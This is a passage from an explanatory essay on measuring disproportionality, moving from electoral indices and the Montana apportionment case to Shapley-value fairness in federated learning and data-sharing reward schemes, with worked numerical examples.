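| Portugal | 15 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Spain | 14 | 9.0 | 10.7 | 11.5 |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 19.6 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

Rounding causes very little of the deviation in parliaments of this size, so measuring against the Sainte-Laguë benchmark gives nearly the same result as the ordinary Loosemore-Hanby index. The choice of benchmark matters more. In Spain's 2008 election, the avoidable deviation was 7.1 per cent by Sainte-Laguë but 4.9 per cent by D'Hondt. D'Hondt favours large parties even in a single national constituency, so the surplus this gives them counts as unavoidable.

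The adjustment matters more when the deviation is small. Denmark's 1998 election was very proportional, with a Loosemore-Hanby index of about 0.9 per cent, or 1.5 of its 175 seats. Arredondo and colleagues give the index as 1.75 per cent because they omit the usual halving. Their table of votes suggests that some of the deviation was avoidable, since both largest remainders and Sainte-Laguë would have moved one seat from the Centre Democrats to Democratic Renewal, a party with 0.3 per cent of the votes and no seats. They nevertheless use the election as an example of a result with no avoidable deviation.

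### Measures written into law

A law can require proportionality without naming an index, so whoever applies the law must choose one. The United Kingdom's *European Parliament (Representation) Act 2003* required the Electoral Commission to give each region at least three members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and to make the ratio of electors to MEPs "as nearly as possible the same" in every region. According to Kestelman, the Commission tested this by adding up the gaps between each region's ratio and the overall ratio.

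Kestelman infers that the test points to Dean's method, a divisor method that compares absolute differences in people per seat. Dean's method does usually give the lowest total. The Commission nevertheless recommended Sainte-Laguë, which evens out MEPs per elector instead, for the 2004 election. Both methods gave the same seats that year, so the disagreement did not have to be settled. The official legislation website now lists the law, the *European Parliament (Representation) Act 2003*, as repealed with effect from 31 December 2020.

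In the United States, the difference did lead to a state losing a seat. In 1991, Montana and Massachusetts brought the country's first court challenges to an apportionment method, according to *Appointment Methods for the House of Representatives and the Court Challenges*. Montana had just lost one of its two seats under equal proportions. It argued for Dean's method, which would have moved a seat from Washington state to Montana and left the other 48 states unchanged. Massachusetts argued for Sainte-Laguë.

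Montana's case reached the Supreme Court as *US Department of Commerce v. Montana* (1992). The ideal district had 572,466 people. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, compares the average district in the two states with this ideal. The last row of the table weights each gap by the state's number of districts:

| Distance from the ideal district | Montana 1 seat, Washington 9 | Montana 2 seats, Washington 8 |
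|---|---|---|
| Montana | 231,189 (40.4%) | 170,638 (42.5%) |
| Washington | 29,361 (5.4%) | 38,527 (6.7%) |
| Sum for the two states | 260,550 | 209,165 |
| Sum over all ten districts | 495,438 | 649,492 |

Montana was right that giving it a second seat would lower the two states' total deviation from the ideal district size, measured in people. But both states would be further from the ideal in percentage terms, with each gap divided by the smaller of the actual and ideal district sizes. A district of about 402,000 differs from the ideal of 572,466 by fewer people than one of 803,655 does, but by a larger percentage.

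Montana's measure also counts Washington's eight or nine districts as one. One of the lower court judges raised this objection, and a footnote in the opinion mentions it. If every district is counted separately, the total deviation is lower when Montana has one seat, even in absolute numbers.

The lower court had ruled for Montana by applying the standard for districts within a state, where populations must be as equal as practicable. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Within a state, a change that reduces absolute differences also reduces relative ones, but between states the two measures can conflict. The Court held that "neither mathematical analysis nor constitutional interpretation provides a conclusive answer" about which measure to use, and it left the choice to Congress.

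Congress had relied partly on a committee of mathematicians from the National Academy of Sciences. The committee examined five divisor methods and found that each was best by some measure of the difference between two states. It recommended equal proportions because that method minimises relative differences in both people per seat and seats per person, and because it is the middle one of the five in how much it favours small states.

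Party interest may also have played a role. When Congress adopted the method in 1941, Arkansas, a Democratic state, gained a seat that would otherwise have gone to Michigan, which leaned Republican. The vote followed party lines, except that Michigan's Democrats voted against the method. A legislature has less opportunity to choose a measure for party advantage if it chooses before the census figures arrive.

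## Measuring how far payoffs lie from Shapley values

The total payoff can vary, unlike the number of seats in a parliament. If every member of a group gets half their Shapley value, the payoffs are proportional to the Shapley values but not equal to them. Before choosing an index, one has to decide whether proportionality or equality matters.

### Equal or only proportional

Subtracting each player's Shapley value from its payoff tests whether the two are equal. Testing proportionality requires first dividing the payoffs by their total and the Shapley values by theirs. Any index that compares seat shares with vote shares can then compare the resulting shares, as long as every Shapley value is positive.

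The three hospitals have Shapley values of φ = (2, 4, 6), so their entitlements are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Suppose the 12 they produce together is money and they split it equally, as (4, 4, 4), so each gets a third of the total. A is then 16.7 percentage points over its entitlement, C is 16.7 points under, and B gets exactly its entitlement.

The Loosemore-Hanby index is 16.7 per cent, the fraction of the money that would have to change hands (2 of the 12, from A to C). The Gallagher index is also 16.7, as it always is when only two participants are off. The Sainte-Laguë index, with shares written as fractions, is

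(1/6)² / (1/6) + (1/6)² / (1/2) = 0.22

For elections, this index is the variance of representation across voters. Here, it is the variance of reward across units of Shapley value. A gets 2 for each unit it contributed, B gets 1 and C gets 0.67. The variance is 0.22, so the standard deviation is 0.47, or 47 per cent of the average reward per unit.

The next table adds the Euclidean distance from the Shapley values, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

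| Payoffs | Total | Euclidean distance | Loosemore-Hanby | Sainte-Laguë |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 2.8 | 16.7% | 0.22 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 8, 12) | 24 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (12, 12, 12) | 36 | 14.1 | 16.7% | 0.22 |

When the payoffs add up to v(N), payoffs proportional to the Shapley values must also equal them, because the Shapley values add up to v(N) too. Proportional payoffs can differ from the Shapley values if some of the output is lost or if the reward can be copied. For money, testing only for proportionality is too lenient, since (1, 2, 3) loses half the output and still scores zero. Testing for equality makes no sense when the reward can be copied, because it counts (4, 8, 12) as a large deviation even though every hospital does better than under (2, 4, 6).

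### The Shapley distance

Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji (2017), in *A Non-Parametric Approach to Testing the Axioms of the Shapley Value*, gave the Euclidean distance between payoffs and Shapley values a name, the *Shapley distance*, and a use beyond measuring size. Its square splits into three parts, one for each axiom in Peyton Young's version of the theorem: symmetry, efficiency and marginality. (Marginality means that a player whose marginal contributions rise should not get less.)

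The calculation moves the payoffs to the Shapley values in three steps:

1. Symmetry: give players who add the same amount to every coalition the average of their payoffs.
2. Efficiency: divide any output that nobody received equally among all the players.
3. Marginality: move the rest of the way to the Shapley values.

The three moves are at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up to the squared distance.

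Aguiar, Pongou and colleagues (2018), in *An Index of Unfairness*, give the example of a business owner who employs his nephew and one other worker. All three together can produce 10, the owner and either worker 9, the two workers 4, and anyone alone nothing. The Shapley values are 5 for the owner and 2.5 for each worker. But the owner lets his nephew skip half his hours, so some potential output is lost, and he pays the nephew 2, the other worker 1 and himself 4.

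The first step changes (2, 1, 4) to (1.5, 1.5, 4), a change with a squared length of 0.5. The second returns the missing 3 units, one to each person, and has a squared length of 3. The result is (2.5, 2.5, 5), so the third step changes nothing. The squared distance is therefore 3.5. The chapter calls this the distance, but the distance is its square root, 1.87. The waste contributes six times as much to the squared distance as the unequal treatment of the workers does. The Loosemore-Hanby index is 10.7 per cent and does not measure the waste.

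Unlike an index for seats, the Shapley distance also uses the characteristic function, so it can distinguish cases with identical shares. In an example from 2017, a project yields 1 if at least one of two people works. A contract pays the first person ¾ for working and gives the second the rest. If both work, their Shapley values are ½ each. If only the first works, they are 1 and 0. In both cases, the payoffs are ¾ and ¼, the Loosemore-Hanby index is 25 per cent, and the squared distance is 1/8. But in the first case the whole deviation is a failure of symmetry, because two equally productive people get different pay. In the second it is a failure of marginality, because someone who did nothing gets a quarter of the output.

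The label "failure of marginality" can be misleading, because it can apply even when payoffs are proportional to Shapley values. Suppose two workers with Shapley values of 2 and 3 pay a 50 per cent tax and get nothing in return. Their payoffs of 1 and 1.5 are in the same ratio as their Shapley values, but 3.85 per cent of the squared distance counts as a failure of marginality. This is because the second step returns the missing 2.5 in equal parts rather than in the ratio 2 to 3, which gives payoffs of 2.25 and 2.75. If the government spent the tax on something both workers valued equally, these would be their actual payoffs, and only the marginality part of the distance would remain.

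The symmetry part is also sensitive to small changes in v. If the nephew could earn 0.01 on his own, he and the other worker would no longer be exact substitutes. The first step would then not change their pay, and nearly the same 0.5 would be counted under marginality instead. Exact substitutes almost never occur when v comes from noisy data, so an analyst has to decide how similar two players must be to count as equal.

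Aguiar and colleagues also use a single set of payoffs to test whether the rule that produced it breaks any of the axioms. If the symmetry or efficiency part is above zero, the rule breaks that axiom. Marginality is harder to test, because it compares what a player gets in two different games and an observer usually sees only one. They therefore calculate the largest marginality part that a rule obeying the axiom could produce, and count only values above that threshold as proof of a violation.

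Marginality is easier to test in games where an extra player never lowers output. If payoffs are never negative and their total never exceeds the output, a rule that obeys marginality must pay nothing to a player who contributes nothing. A single payment to such a player therefore shows that the rule breaks the axiom.

The 2018 chapter adds an axiomatic argument for the distance. An arbitrator tells a group to replace its current payoffs with fair ones, which the group chooses from a given set. The choice must not depend on names, and it must not change when options the group would not have chosen are removed. Aguiar and colleagues show that the group then picks the fair payoffs closest to its current ones. If fairness means symmetry, efficiency and marginality, the only fair payoffs are the Shapley values, so the distance to them measures how unfair the current payoffs are.

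I find this argument weaker than the one that singles out the Loosemore-Hanby index. When the set of fair payoffs has only one member, every distance leads to the same choice, so the choice is no reason to prefer one distance over another. The chapter accepts that different distances give different indices and defends the Euclidean one by its decomposition, which is the better reason to use it.

All these examples are invented. Real data are hard to get because the calculation needs the output of every possible subgroup, and a firm rarely finds out what it would have produced with only some of its staff. Aguiar and colleagues suggest using laboratory experiments, such as one by de Clippel and Rozen (2013), in which the experimenters set v and can compare the Shapley values with people's opinions on how to divide the output.

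### How other rules deviate from the Shapley value

One can also compare whole rules instead of single sets of payoffs. Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, does this for three well-known alternatives to the Shapley value:

- The *Banzhaf value* is a player's average marginal contribution when every coalition of the others is equally likely.
- *Equal surplus division* gives each player what it could produce alone, plus an equal part of whatever remains.
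- The *solidarity value* works like the Shapley value, but a player who joins a coalition gets the average marginal contribution of all its members instead of its own.

Feys measures the distance between two rules with *unanimity games*, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of a given group and 0 otherwise. With four players, there are 15 such games, one for each possible group. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two rules' payoffs to each player across all 15 games. This sum splits into a part along the line from the Shapley value to equal division and a part at right angles to that line.

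The first two columns of figures below apply each rule to the hospital game. The last two are for four players.

| Rule | Payoffs to the hospitals | Loosemore-Hanby | Squared distance from Shapley | Part along the egalitarian line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | (2, 4, 6) | 0 | 0.15 | 1% |
| Equal surplus division | (1, 4, 7) | 8.3% | 1.83 | 38% |
| Solidarity | (3.08, 4, 4.92) | 9.0% | 2.19 | 99.6% |
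| Equal division | (4, 4, 4) | 16.7% | 4.83 | 100% |

The percentages in the last column describe the direction of a deviation. Banzhaf has the lowest percentage but is by far the closest to the Shapley value. The solidarity value deviates much more, and nearly all of its deviation makes payoffs more equal. A mixture of about one third Shapley value and two thirds equal division is very close to the solidarity value.

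Most of Banzhaf's deviation comes from payoffs that do not add up to v(N). If all four players are needed to produce 1, Banzhaf gives each of them 1/8, so half the output is left over. Such missing output makes up six sevenths of its squared distance. In every unanimity game the Banzhaf payoffs are exactly proportional to the Shapley values, so an index based on shares would be zero in all 15. (In games that combine several unanimity games, the shares can differ too.)

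A rule's figure does not predict its result in a particular game. Equal surplus division leans towards equality on average, but it gives the hospitals less equal payoffs than the Shapley values do. The hospitals produce 18 separately and only 12 together, so the "surplus" is a loss of 6, and taking 2 from each leaves (1, 4, 7).

The percentages also change with the number of players. Banzhaf's is zero for three players and approaches 50 per cent as the number grows, while the other two approach 100. They also depend on the weights. Feys weights every unanimity game equally, and giving large groups more weight would change the figures.

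### Scoring estimated Shapley values

In machine learning, one can often compute v. In *federated learning*, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and v is the quality of the model that each coalition could train. But exact Shapley values require a separate model for every coalition, which means more than a million models for 20 organisations. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) calls this much computation prohibitive in practice. Researchers therefore estimate the values and need a score for how good the estimates are.

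Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, a survey of the field, list the Pearson correlation between estimated and true Shapley values as such a score and treat a higher correlation as fairer. This is how correlation compares with other possible scores when the true values are (2, 4, 6):

| Estimate or payoffs | Correlation | Cosine | Euclidean distance | Largest difference | Loosemore-Hanby |
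|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 4, 5) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 1 | 8.3% |
| (2, 5, 5) | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 1 | 8.3% |
| (4, 4, 4) | undefined | 0.93 | 2.8 | 2 | 16.7% |

The payoffs (3, 4, 5) correlate perfectly with the Shapley values but are not proportional to them. A gets 50% more than its Shapley value, and C gets a sixth less. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number preserves both correlation and proportionality, but adding the same amount to every payoff preserves only the correlation.

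Reasonable rules produce such payoffs. One gives each player what it adds by joining last (here 1, 2 and 3) and divides the remaining 6 equally, so the payoffs are (3, 4, 5). Dragan, Driessen and Funaki (1996), in *Collinearity between the Shapley value and the egalitarian division rules*, note that with three players the Shapley value always lies halfway between this rule's payoffs and those of equal surplus division, here (1, 4, 7).

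Any mixture of the Shapley value and equal division also has a correlation of 1, until the payoffs are equal. At 95 per cent equal division, the hospitals get (3.9, 4.0, 4.1) and the correlation is still 1, but the Loosemore-Hanby index is 15.8 per cent. Correlation therefore misses the kind of deviation that makes up 99.6 per cent of the solidarity value's distance. It is a fair test of estimates that only have to identify the better datasets, but a poor test of estimates that determine pay.

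The survey also includes Jain's index, (Σx)² / (n Σx²), which measures how equal a list of outcomes is. Applied to payoffs, it would give (4, 4, 4) the maximum score of 1 and the Shapley values themselves 0.86. To test proportionality, one would have to apply the index to each payoff divided by its Shapley value.

Cosine can be confusing in this field because it often compares things other than payoffs and Shapley values. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) describes methods that estimate a participant's contribution from the cosine between its model and the shared one. A high value means that the two models are similar, whether or not rewards are proportional to Shapley values.

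In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) score rewards with the Loosemore-Hanby formula, apparently without referring to elections. Their "reward fairness" score is 1 − ½ Σ |rₖ − mₖ|, where rₖ is a participant's share of the reward and mₖ is its entitlement. The participants own separate models that make predictions together. Each participant's entitlement is its model's share of total accuracy instead of a Shapley value, though Seo and colleagues question whether accuracy is the right measure of contribution.

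They tested whether one could set fair rewards without knowing the correct answers, by giving larger rewards to models that were confident or agreed with the group. When the participants' data were similar, every method scored about the same as equal rewards. When the data were very different, all the methods did worse, and rewarding confidence or agreement was sometimes less fair than equal rewards.

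Equal rewards are hard to beat on this score. If five models have accuracies of 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 per cent, equal rewards get 0.85 out of 1, even though the best model is three times as accurate as the worst. A study that uses this score should report how much a method improves on equal rewards, since a score of 0.85 looks good by itself.

### Zero and negative Shapley values

A party with zero votes usually did not run on that ballot, but a player with a Shapley value of zero normally took part and, on average, added nothing. In the contract example, the Sainte-Laguë index is 0.25 when both people work and infinite when only the first works, although the payoffs are the same.

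Negative values cause worse trouble, because the result can look sensible. Take the earlier game with Shapley values of 3 and −1, where the entitlements are 150 and −50 per cent. If A gets the whole 2 and B gets nothing, the Sainte-Laguë index is

(1 − 1.5)² / 1.5 + (0 + 0.5)² / (−0.5) = −0.33

This is below zero, the value for a perfectly proportional division, so an algorithm that minimised the index would choose this division over the correct one.

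The Loosemore-Hanby index is 50 per cent, which still has a clear meaning, since B would have to pay 1 to A, half of the total of 2. But the index can exceed 100 per cent when some values are negative. With Shapley values of 3 and −2, which sum to 1, it is 200 per cent if A gets everything. The Euclidean distance does not depend on shares, so it is the safer choice in such cases.

One could also replace negative values with zero before computing the shares. In the first example this makes A's entitlement 100 per cent, and the deviation disappears. This may be a reasonable policy, since few organisations would join a project that might require them to pay, but it changes the target, so the report should state it. Aguiar and colleagues (2017) avoid negative Shapley values by considering only games where an extra player never lowers output. Machine learning does not always meet this condition,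 because corrupted or mislabelled data can make a model worse.

### A target that moves

Two estimates of the same Shapley value, unlike two counts of the same votes, often differ because training a model and choosing which coalitions to test both involve chance. Jia and Pei (2026) point out in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* that even an exact Shapley value is random if each participant's data are a random sample, and they derive its mean and variance.

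Noise in the estimated Shapley values makes a fair division look unfair. Suppose the hospitals' payoffs equal their true Shapley values, (2, 4, 6), but the estimate of those values is equally likely to be (3, 4, 5) or (1, 4, 7). The estimates are right on average, yet the Loosemore-Hanby index is 8.3 per cent every time, because errors in either direction count as gaps. In this case, averaging the estimates before computing the index brings it to zero.

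*FedRandom* (2026) takes an average for a related reason. Shapley estimates in federated learning vary a lot with the method used to combine the participants' updates into one model, so *FedRandom* treats the results of different methods as noisy samples of one true contribution. Averaging them helps only if that true value exists. *TRIP-Shapley* notes that there is no generally accepted ground truth for contributions and uses the Shapley value as a reference because earlier work did.

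An organisation that sets payments in proportion to its estimates of Shapley values needs a second, independent set of estimates to check those payments. If it uses the same estimates for both, the index will be zero however bad the estimates are.

More computing power can reduce noise, but it cannot determine which v to use. Suppose the hospitals decide that a program trained by one hospital alone is too unreliable to have any value, and set v(A), v(B) and v(C) to zero. The Shapley values change from (2, 4, 6) to (3.5, 4, 4.5), and the Loosemore-Hanby index of an equal split falls from 16.7 to 4.2 per cent, even though the payoffs stay the same.

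*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) tested this kind of choice on real datasets, including how to value small coalitions. The payout depended significantly on the choice for most of the individuals whose data it valued. Whoever sets v can therefore favour particular participants without changing the division rule. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) adds that a participant may contribute differently to a model's accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack, so one project may have several lists of entitlements.

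Even with a fixed v, a newcomer can change how much two existing players deserve relative to each other. Without B, the Shapley values of A and C would be 2 and 8, a ratio of 1 to 4. With B they are 2 and 6, a ratio of 1 to 3, because B's data overlap more with C's than with A's. In an election, a new party that wins only new votes leaves the ratio between two older parties' votes unchanged. The Sainte-Laguë index passes the test for newcomers in elections, but here the target ratio between A and C has changed. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) studies the general question of how a data owner's exact Shapley value changes as more owners join.

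### Is the Shapley value the right target?

All of this assumes that people should get their Shapley values. In *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) propose a different standard for some cases. Suppose two farmers own 3 and 1 hectares of land. They can grow 3 and 1 tonnes separately, or 8 tonnes together. The Shapley value splits the extra 4 tonnes equally, which gives them 5 and 3. The *proportional Shapley value* splits it in the ratio of what they could grow alone, which gives them 6 and 2. Each then gets 2 tonnes per hectare, which many people would find more natural.

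Others object to rewarding contribution. Feys notes that a member of society who is unable to contribute may still deserve part of what the group produces, and mixing the Shapley value with equal division gives that person a minimum share. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) found that almost a third of the papers it reviewed define fairness as reward according to contribution, and that many of these use schemes that give worse models to participants who contribute less. If a participant is a hospital, its patients suffer from the worse model. The review argues that such schemes mainly protect the system from free riders and that calling them fair hides this harm.

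*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation* gives the usual reply that no other rule satisfies all the axioms, so anyone who prefers a different rule should name the axiom they would drop. This works well against someone who dislikes the result and offers no principle, but not against Béal and colleagues, who openly give up additivity. The point about patients is partly about the form of the reward, since hospitals could all use the best model and settle their different contributions in money.

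The dispute matters less for measurement than it might seem, because the indices can be used with any list of entitlements. The proportional Shapley values of the three hospitals are (2.5, 4.4, 5.1). Measured against these values, an equal split has a Loosemore-Hanby index of 12.5 per cent instead of 16.7 per cent, and A still gets too much.

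## Setting rewards when Shapley proportions would break up the group

A deviation index can help to set rewards as well as measure them. If proportionality is the only aim, one can multiply the Shapley values by a constant, without an index. But if proportional rewards would lead some members to leave, one wants the least disproportional rewards that keep the group together, and which rewards those are depends on the index.

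Chen studied this problem in 2019 for data owners who train a model together and can each receive a copy worth up to v(N). A central agency, such as a government body, can give weaker models to those who contributed less.

### When a group has a reason to leave

When rewards are paid in money, a group has a reason to leave if its members together receive less than they could produce on their own. This test is too weak when the reward can be copied. Suppose three owners can train models worth 1 alone, 2 in pairs and 3 together, and each receives a model worth 1.5. Any pair receives 3 in total, more than the 2 it could produce. But if two owners left, each could have a copy of the model they trained together, which is worth 2 rather than 1.5.

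Chen therefore calls rewards stable if every possible group has at least one member who already receives as much as the group could produce. The group cannot form without that member, who gains nothing by leaving.

Nobody has to check every possible group. Chen shows that one check per owner is enough if extra data never make a model less valuable. Number the owners from the lowest reward to the highest. The rewards are stable exactly when

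xᵢ ≥ v({1, 2, …, i}) for every owner i

To see why, take any group and call its best-rewarded member k. Everyone in the group is at or before k in the line, so the group cannot produce more than everyone up to k could. Since k receives that much, k will stay. The condition is also necessary, because the owners up to k could leave as a group, and k is content to stay if any of them is.

The last owner in the line must therefore receive v(N). If rewards also have to be proportional, this fixes all the others at φᵢ · v(N)/φₙ, so there is only one candidate to test. For the three hospitals, whose Shapley values are (2, 4, 6), the test gives:

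| Hospital | Proportional reward | Minimum for stability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | v(A) = 3 |
| B | 8 | v(AB) = 9 |
| C | 12 | v(ABC) = 12 |

B's reward is too low to keep the group together. A and B could leave C and train a program worth 9, which would make both better off than their rewards of 4 and 8. No rewards in this game are both stable and proportional.

The agency could keep the proportions and make leaving less attractive. B is 1 short, so (4, 8, 12) would hold the group together if every member that left faced a penalty of at least 1. The agency could also offer B some other benefit worth 1. If neither is possible, it has to give up exact proportionality.

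### Two indices for pairs of owners

Chen proposes to compare the ratio of two owners' rewards with the ratio of their Shapley values, and to do this for every pair:

- Sum index: Σ |φᵢ/φⱼ − xᵢ/xⱼ|
- Maximum index: max |φᵢ/φⱼ − xᵢ/xⱼ|

Both run over ordered pairs, so B's ratio to C and C's ratio to B count separately. The agency chooses the stable rewards with the lowest value. (The dissertation numbers these formulas (6) and (7) but calls them (5) and (6) when it discusses their drawbacks. Its source for the 19 known indices appears as "Alexander, K. (2012)", but this is Alexander Karpov's article of 2008.)

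In the hospital game, C must receive exactly 12. B needs at least 9, and any more would take it further from its proportional 8. Only A's reward, a, remains to be set.

If a is 4, A and C keep their ratio of 1 to 3, and only the four terms involving B are nonzero. They are 0.056 and 0.25 for the pair A and B, and 0.083 and 0.167 for B and C, for a total of 0.556. Raising a would improve A's ratio to B but worsen A's ratio to C by more. At 4.5, A again gets exactly half as much as B, but the sum is 0.625. The sum index is therefore lowest at (4, 9, 12).

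The maximum index is lowest, and equal, for every reward to A between 4.154 and 4.235, so there is no single best reward. C's ratio to B is 12/9, which is 1/6 (0.167) below its target of 1.5 whatever A receives. A's reward, a, therefore affects the index only if B's or C's ratio to A misses its target by more than 1/6. For B's ratio, 9/a − 2 ≤ 1/6 requires a to be at least 4.154. For C's ratio, 3 − 12/a ≤ 1/6 requires a to be at most 4.235.

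Chen mentions this drawback of the maximum index. As with seats, one can break the tie by choosing the tied allocation with the smallest second-largest gap. This gives a = 4.2, where B's and C's ratios to A are both off by 0.143.

Minimizing an index based on shares is another way to set the rewards. The Loosemore-Hanby index is also lowest at a = 4.2, where the rewards total 25.2 and A gets exactly the one sixth it is entitled to. B's share is 2.4 percentage points too high and C's is 2.4 too low. The Sainte-Laguë index is lowest at 4.21, and the angle between the two lists is smallest at 4.17. All the indices put A's reward between 4 and 4.24. They agree closely because stability already fixes the other two rewards.

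The choice needs more care when two owners contribute the same. Suppose A and B are each worth 5 alone and 9 together, C is worth 9 alone and 11 with either of them, and all three are worth 12. The Shapley values are (3, 3, 6), so proportional rewards would be (6, 6, 12), and A and B would leave together to get 9 each. The agency can prevent this by giving just one of them 9. The sum index is 1.75 for (6, 9, 12) and 1.83 for (9, 9, 12), so minimising it would give identical owners different rewards. Minimising the Loosemore-Hanby index leads to (7, 9, 12), which also rewards A and B differently.

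Chen allows for this by adding conditions to the minimisation. Equal contributions must earn equal rewards, a larger contribution must earn a larger reward, and an owner who contributes nothing must get nothing. The example shows that the first condition can be necessary even when the index looks reasonable.

### Seven owners and two ways of valuing data

Chen tested the method on artificial datasets with seven owners. Owner 1 had a single data point at the origin, which is useless for estimating the slope of a line. Owners 3 and 4 had almost identical data.

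He valued the data in two ways. *Fisher information* measures how precisely the data determine the model's parameters, and in this experiment the values of separate datasets simply add up. *Mutual information* measures how much the data reduce the uncertainty that existed beforehand, so extra data add less when there are already plenty. The proportional rewards and the Fisher minimums below follow from his Shapley values:

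| Owner | Shapley value (Fisher) | Proportional reward | Minimum for stability | Shapley value (mutual) | Proportional reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 162 | 379 | 162 | 1.404 | 6.73 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,169 | 662 | 1.613 | 7.74 |
| 4 | 501 | 1,171 | 1,163 | 1.617 | 7.76 |
| 5 | 1,007 | 2,354 | 2,170 | 1.884 | 9.04 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 7,019 | 5,173 | 2.314 | 11.10 |
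| 7 | 3,868 | 9,041 | 9,041 | 2.327 | 11.16 |

With Fisher information, the proportional rewards are stable, though owner 4's reward exceeds its minimum by less than 1 per cent. With mutual information, owners 2, 3, 4 and 5 all receive less than their minimums. According to Chen, this happens because their data add little to a large group that already has plenty, so their Shapley values are low compared with what the smaller owners could produce together.

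For the second case, Chen minimised the sum index among stable rewards. Owner 1 still received nothing and owners 3 and 4 still received equal rewards, but the other rewards were no longer proportional. He considered the outcome reasonable, but it comes from a single artificial example, and he did not report what the maximum index would have given.

He also tried real data on breast tumours, which he divided among three imaginary hospitals and valued by Fisher information. The hospitals' Shapley values were 317, 1,369 and 2,801, and the proportional rewards of 508, 2,194 and 4,488 were stable.

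Stability is more likely, but not guaranteed, when a group's value is the sum of its members' values. Suppose four owners have data worth 1 each and a fifth has data worth 4. Proportional rewards are then 2 for each small owner and 8 for the large one. But the four small owners could leave together and each have a model worth 4.

This matters for *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which also values contributions additively and makes the basic rewards proportional to them. The owners share predictions instead of data and can pay for more predictions. Hu and colleagues check whether each owner gains by taking part, at least approximately, but not whether a group could do better by leaving.

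Improving one owner's data can also make stable rewards unstable. In the Fisher case, suppose owner 4's value to every group rises by the same amount. Owner 5's minimum rises by the full amount, because it includes owner 4's data, but its proportional reward rises by only about a quarter as much. Chen calculated that the rewards stay stable up to an increase of about 249. At an increase of 400, owner 5's reward is below its minimum.

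A newcomer can have the same effect. Chen says that a newcomer who adds the same value to every group does not affect the conditions for owners who contribute less. This is wrong if the newcomer becomes the largest contributor. For example, two owners with data worth 1 each can both have a model worth 2. If a third joins with data worth 10, proportional rewards are (1.2, 1.2, 12), and the first two would do better to leave together.

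The measure of value should reflect what the models are actually worth, and stability should be a result of that choice. Chen warns against choosing a measure because it makes proportional rewards stable.

### Contributions close to zero

Chen's indices divide one owner's Shapley value by another's, so the ratios can become extreme when a value is close to zero. With mutual information, owner 7's value is 2.327 and owner 1's is 0.002, a ratio of about 1,160. Among owners 2 to 7, no ratio is higher than 1.7.

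The terms that involve owner 1 can therefore outweigh all the others. Suppose stability requires raising owner 2's reward from 6.73 to 8. Its ratio to owner 7's reward changes by only 0.11, but its ratio to owner 1's rises from 702 to 834. Minimising the sum would give most weight to the ratios involving owner 1, even though owner 1's data are practically worthless.

The published value of 0.002 is also rounded, so the exact value could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025, and the ratio anywhere from about 930 to 1,550. The width of that range is hundreds of times larger than any ratio between the other owners.

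With Fisher information, owner 1's Shapley value is exactly zero, so the ratio is undefined. One could give owner 1 nothing and leave it out of the index, but someone would then have to decide how small a contribution must be to count as zero, and a small estimation error could move an owner across that threshold.

Small vote shares can distort indices for elections too, but the Sainte-Laguë index weights each party's ratio by its votes, whereas Chen's sum gives every pair the same weight. Comparing shares avoids the problem, because owner 1's entitlement is only 0.02 per cent of the total and so has almost no effect on the Loosemore-Hanby index.

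### Raising Shapley values to a power

*Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) takes a different approach that needs no index. It keeps a fixed relation between contributions and rewards, but makes it less steep than exact proportionality.

Their first example of this failure is even simpler than the hospital one. Two owners have data worth 7 and 5 alone and 8 together, so their Shapley values are 5 and 3. If the first owner receives the full model, worth 8, a proportional reward for the second is 8 · 3/5 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 it could get alone.

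Sim and colleagues therefore set each reward to

rᵢ = (φᵢ/φ*)^ρ · v(N)

where φ* is the highest Shapley value. At ρ = 1 the rewards are proportional. As ρ falls, everyone below the top gets more, until at ρ = 0 all owners with a positive Shapley value receive the best model. For any ρ above zero, a larger Shapley value earns a larger reward. In the example with two owners, ρ = 0.92 gives the second owner exactly 5.

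The same formula shows how far ρ has to fall to make the rewards stable. Let Cᵢ be the group of owners whose Shapley values are no higher than i's. Stability requires rᵢ to be at least v(Cᵢ), and taking logarithms gives

ρ ≤ log(v(Cᵢ)/v(N)) / log(φᵢ/φ*)

for every owner below the top. If the only aim is that nobody does better alone, vᵢ replaces v(Cᵢ).

The stability limit for hospital A is log(3/12)/log(2/6) = 1.26, which exact proportionality (ρ = 1) satisfies. For B it is log(9/12)/log(4/6) = 0.71, which exact proportionality exceeds. The agency has to use the lower limit, and ρ = 0.71 gives rewards of (5.50, 9, 12). A therefore receives 38 per cent more than its proportional reward, although only B's proportional reward was too low.

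Giving A a better copy doesn't directly harm B or C, since their own programs stay the same. If the hospitals only want good diagnoses, the power rule looks better than the sum index, because it leaves nobody worse off than under (4, 9, 12). But if they compete for patients, B and C may care that A has caught up.

The two approaches can differ much more. Suppose A and B could train a program worth 11.9 on their own, instead of 9. The Shapley values become (2.48, 4.48, 5.03). Minimising the sum index gives (5.92, 11.9, 12), but the power rule needs ρ = 0.07 and gives (11.40, 11.9, 12). Under the power rule, A gets nearly the best program, although stability requires only that A get 3.

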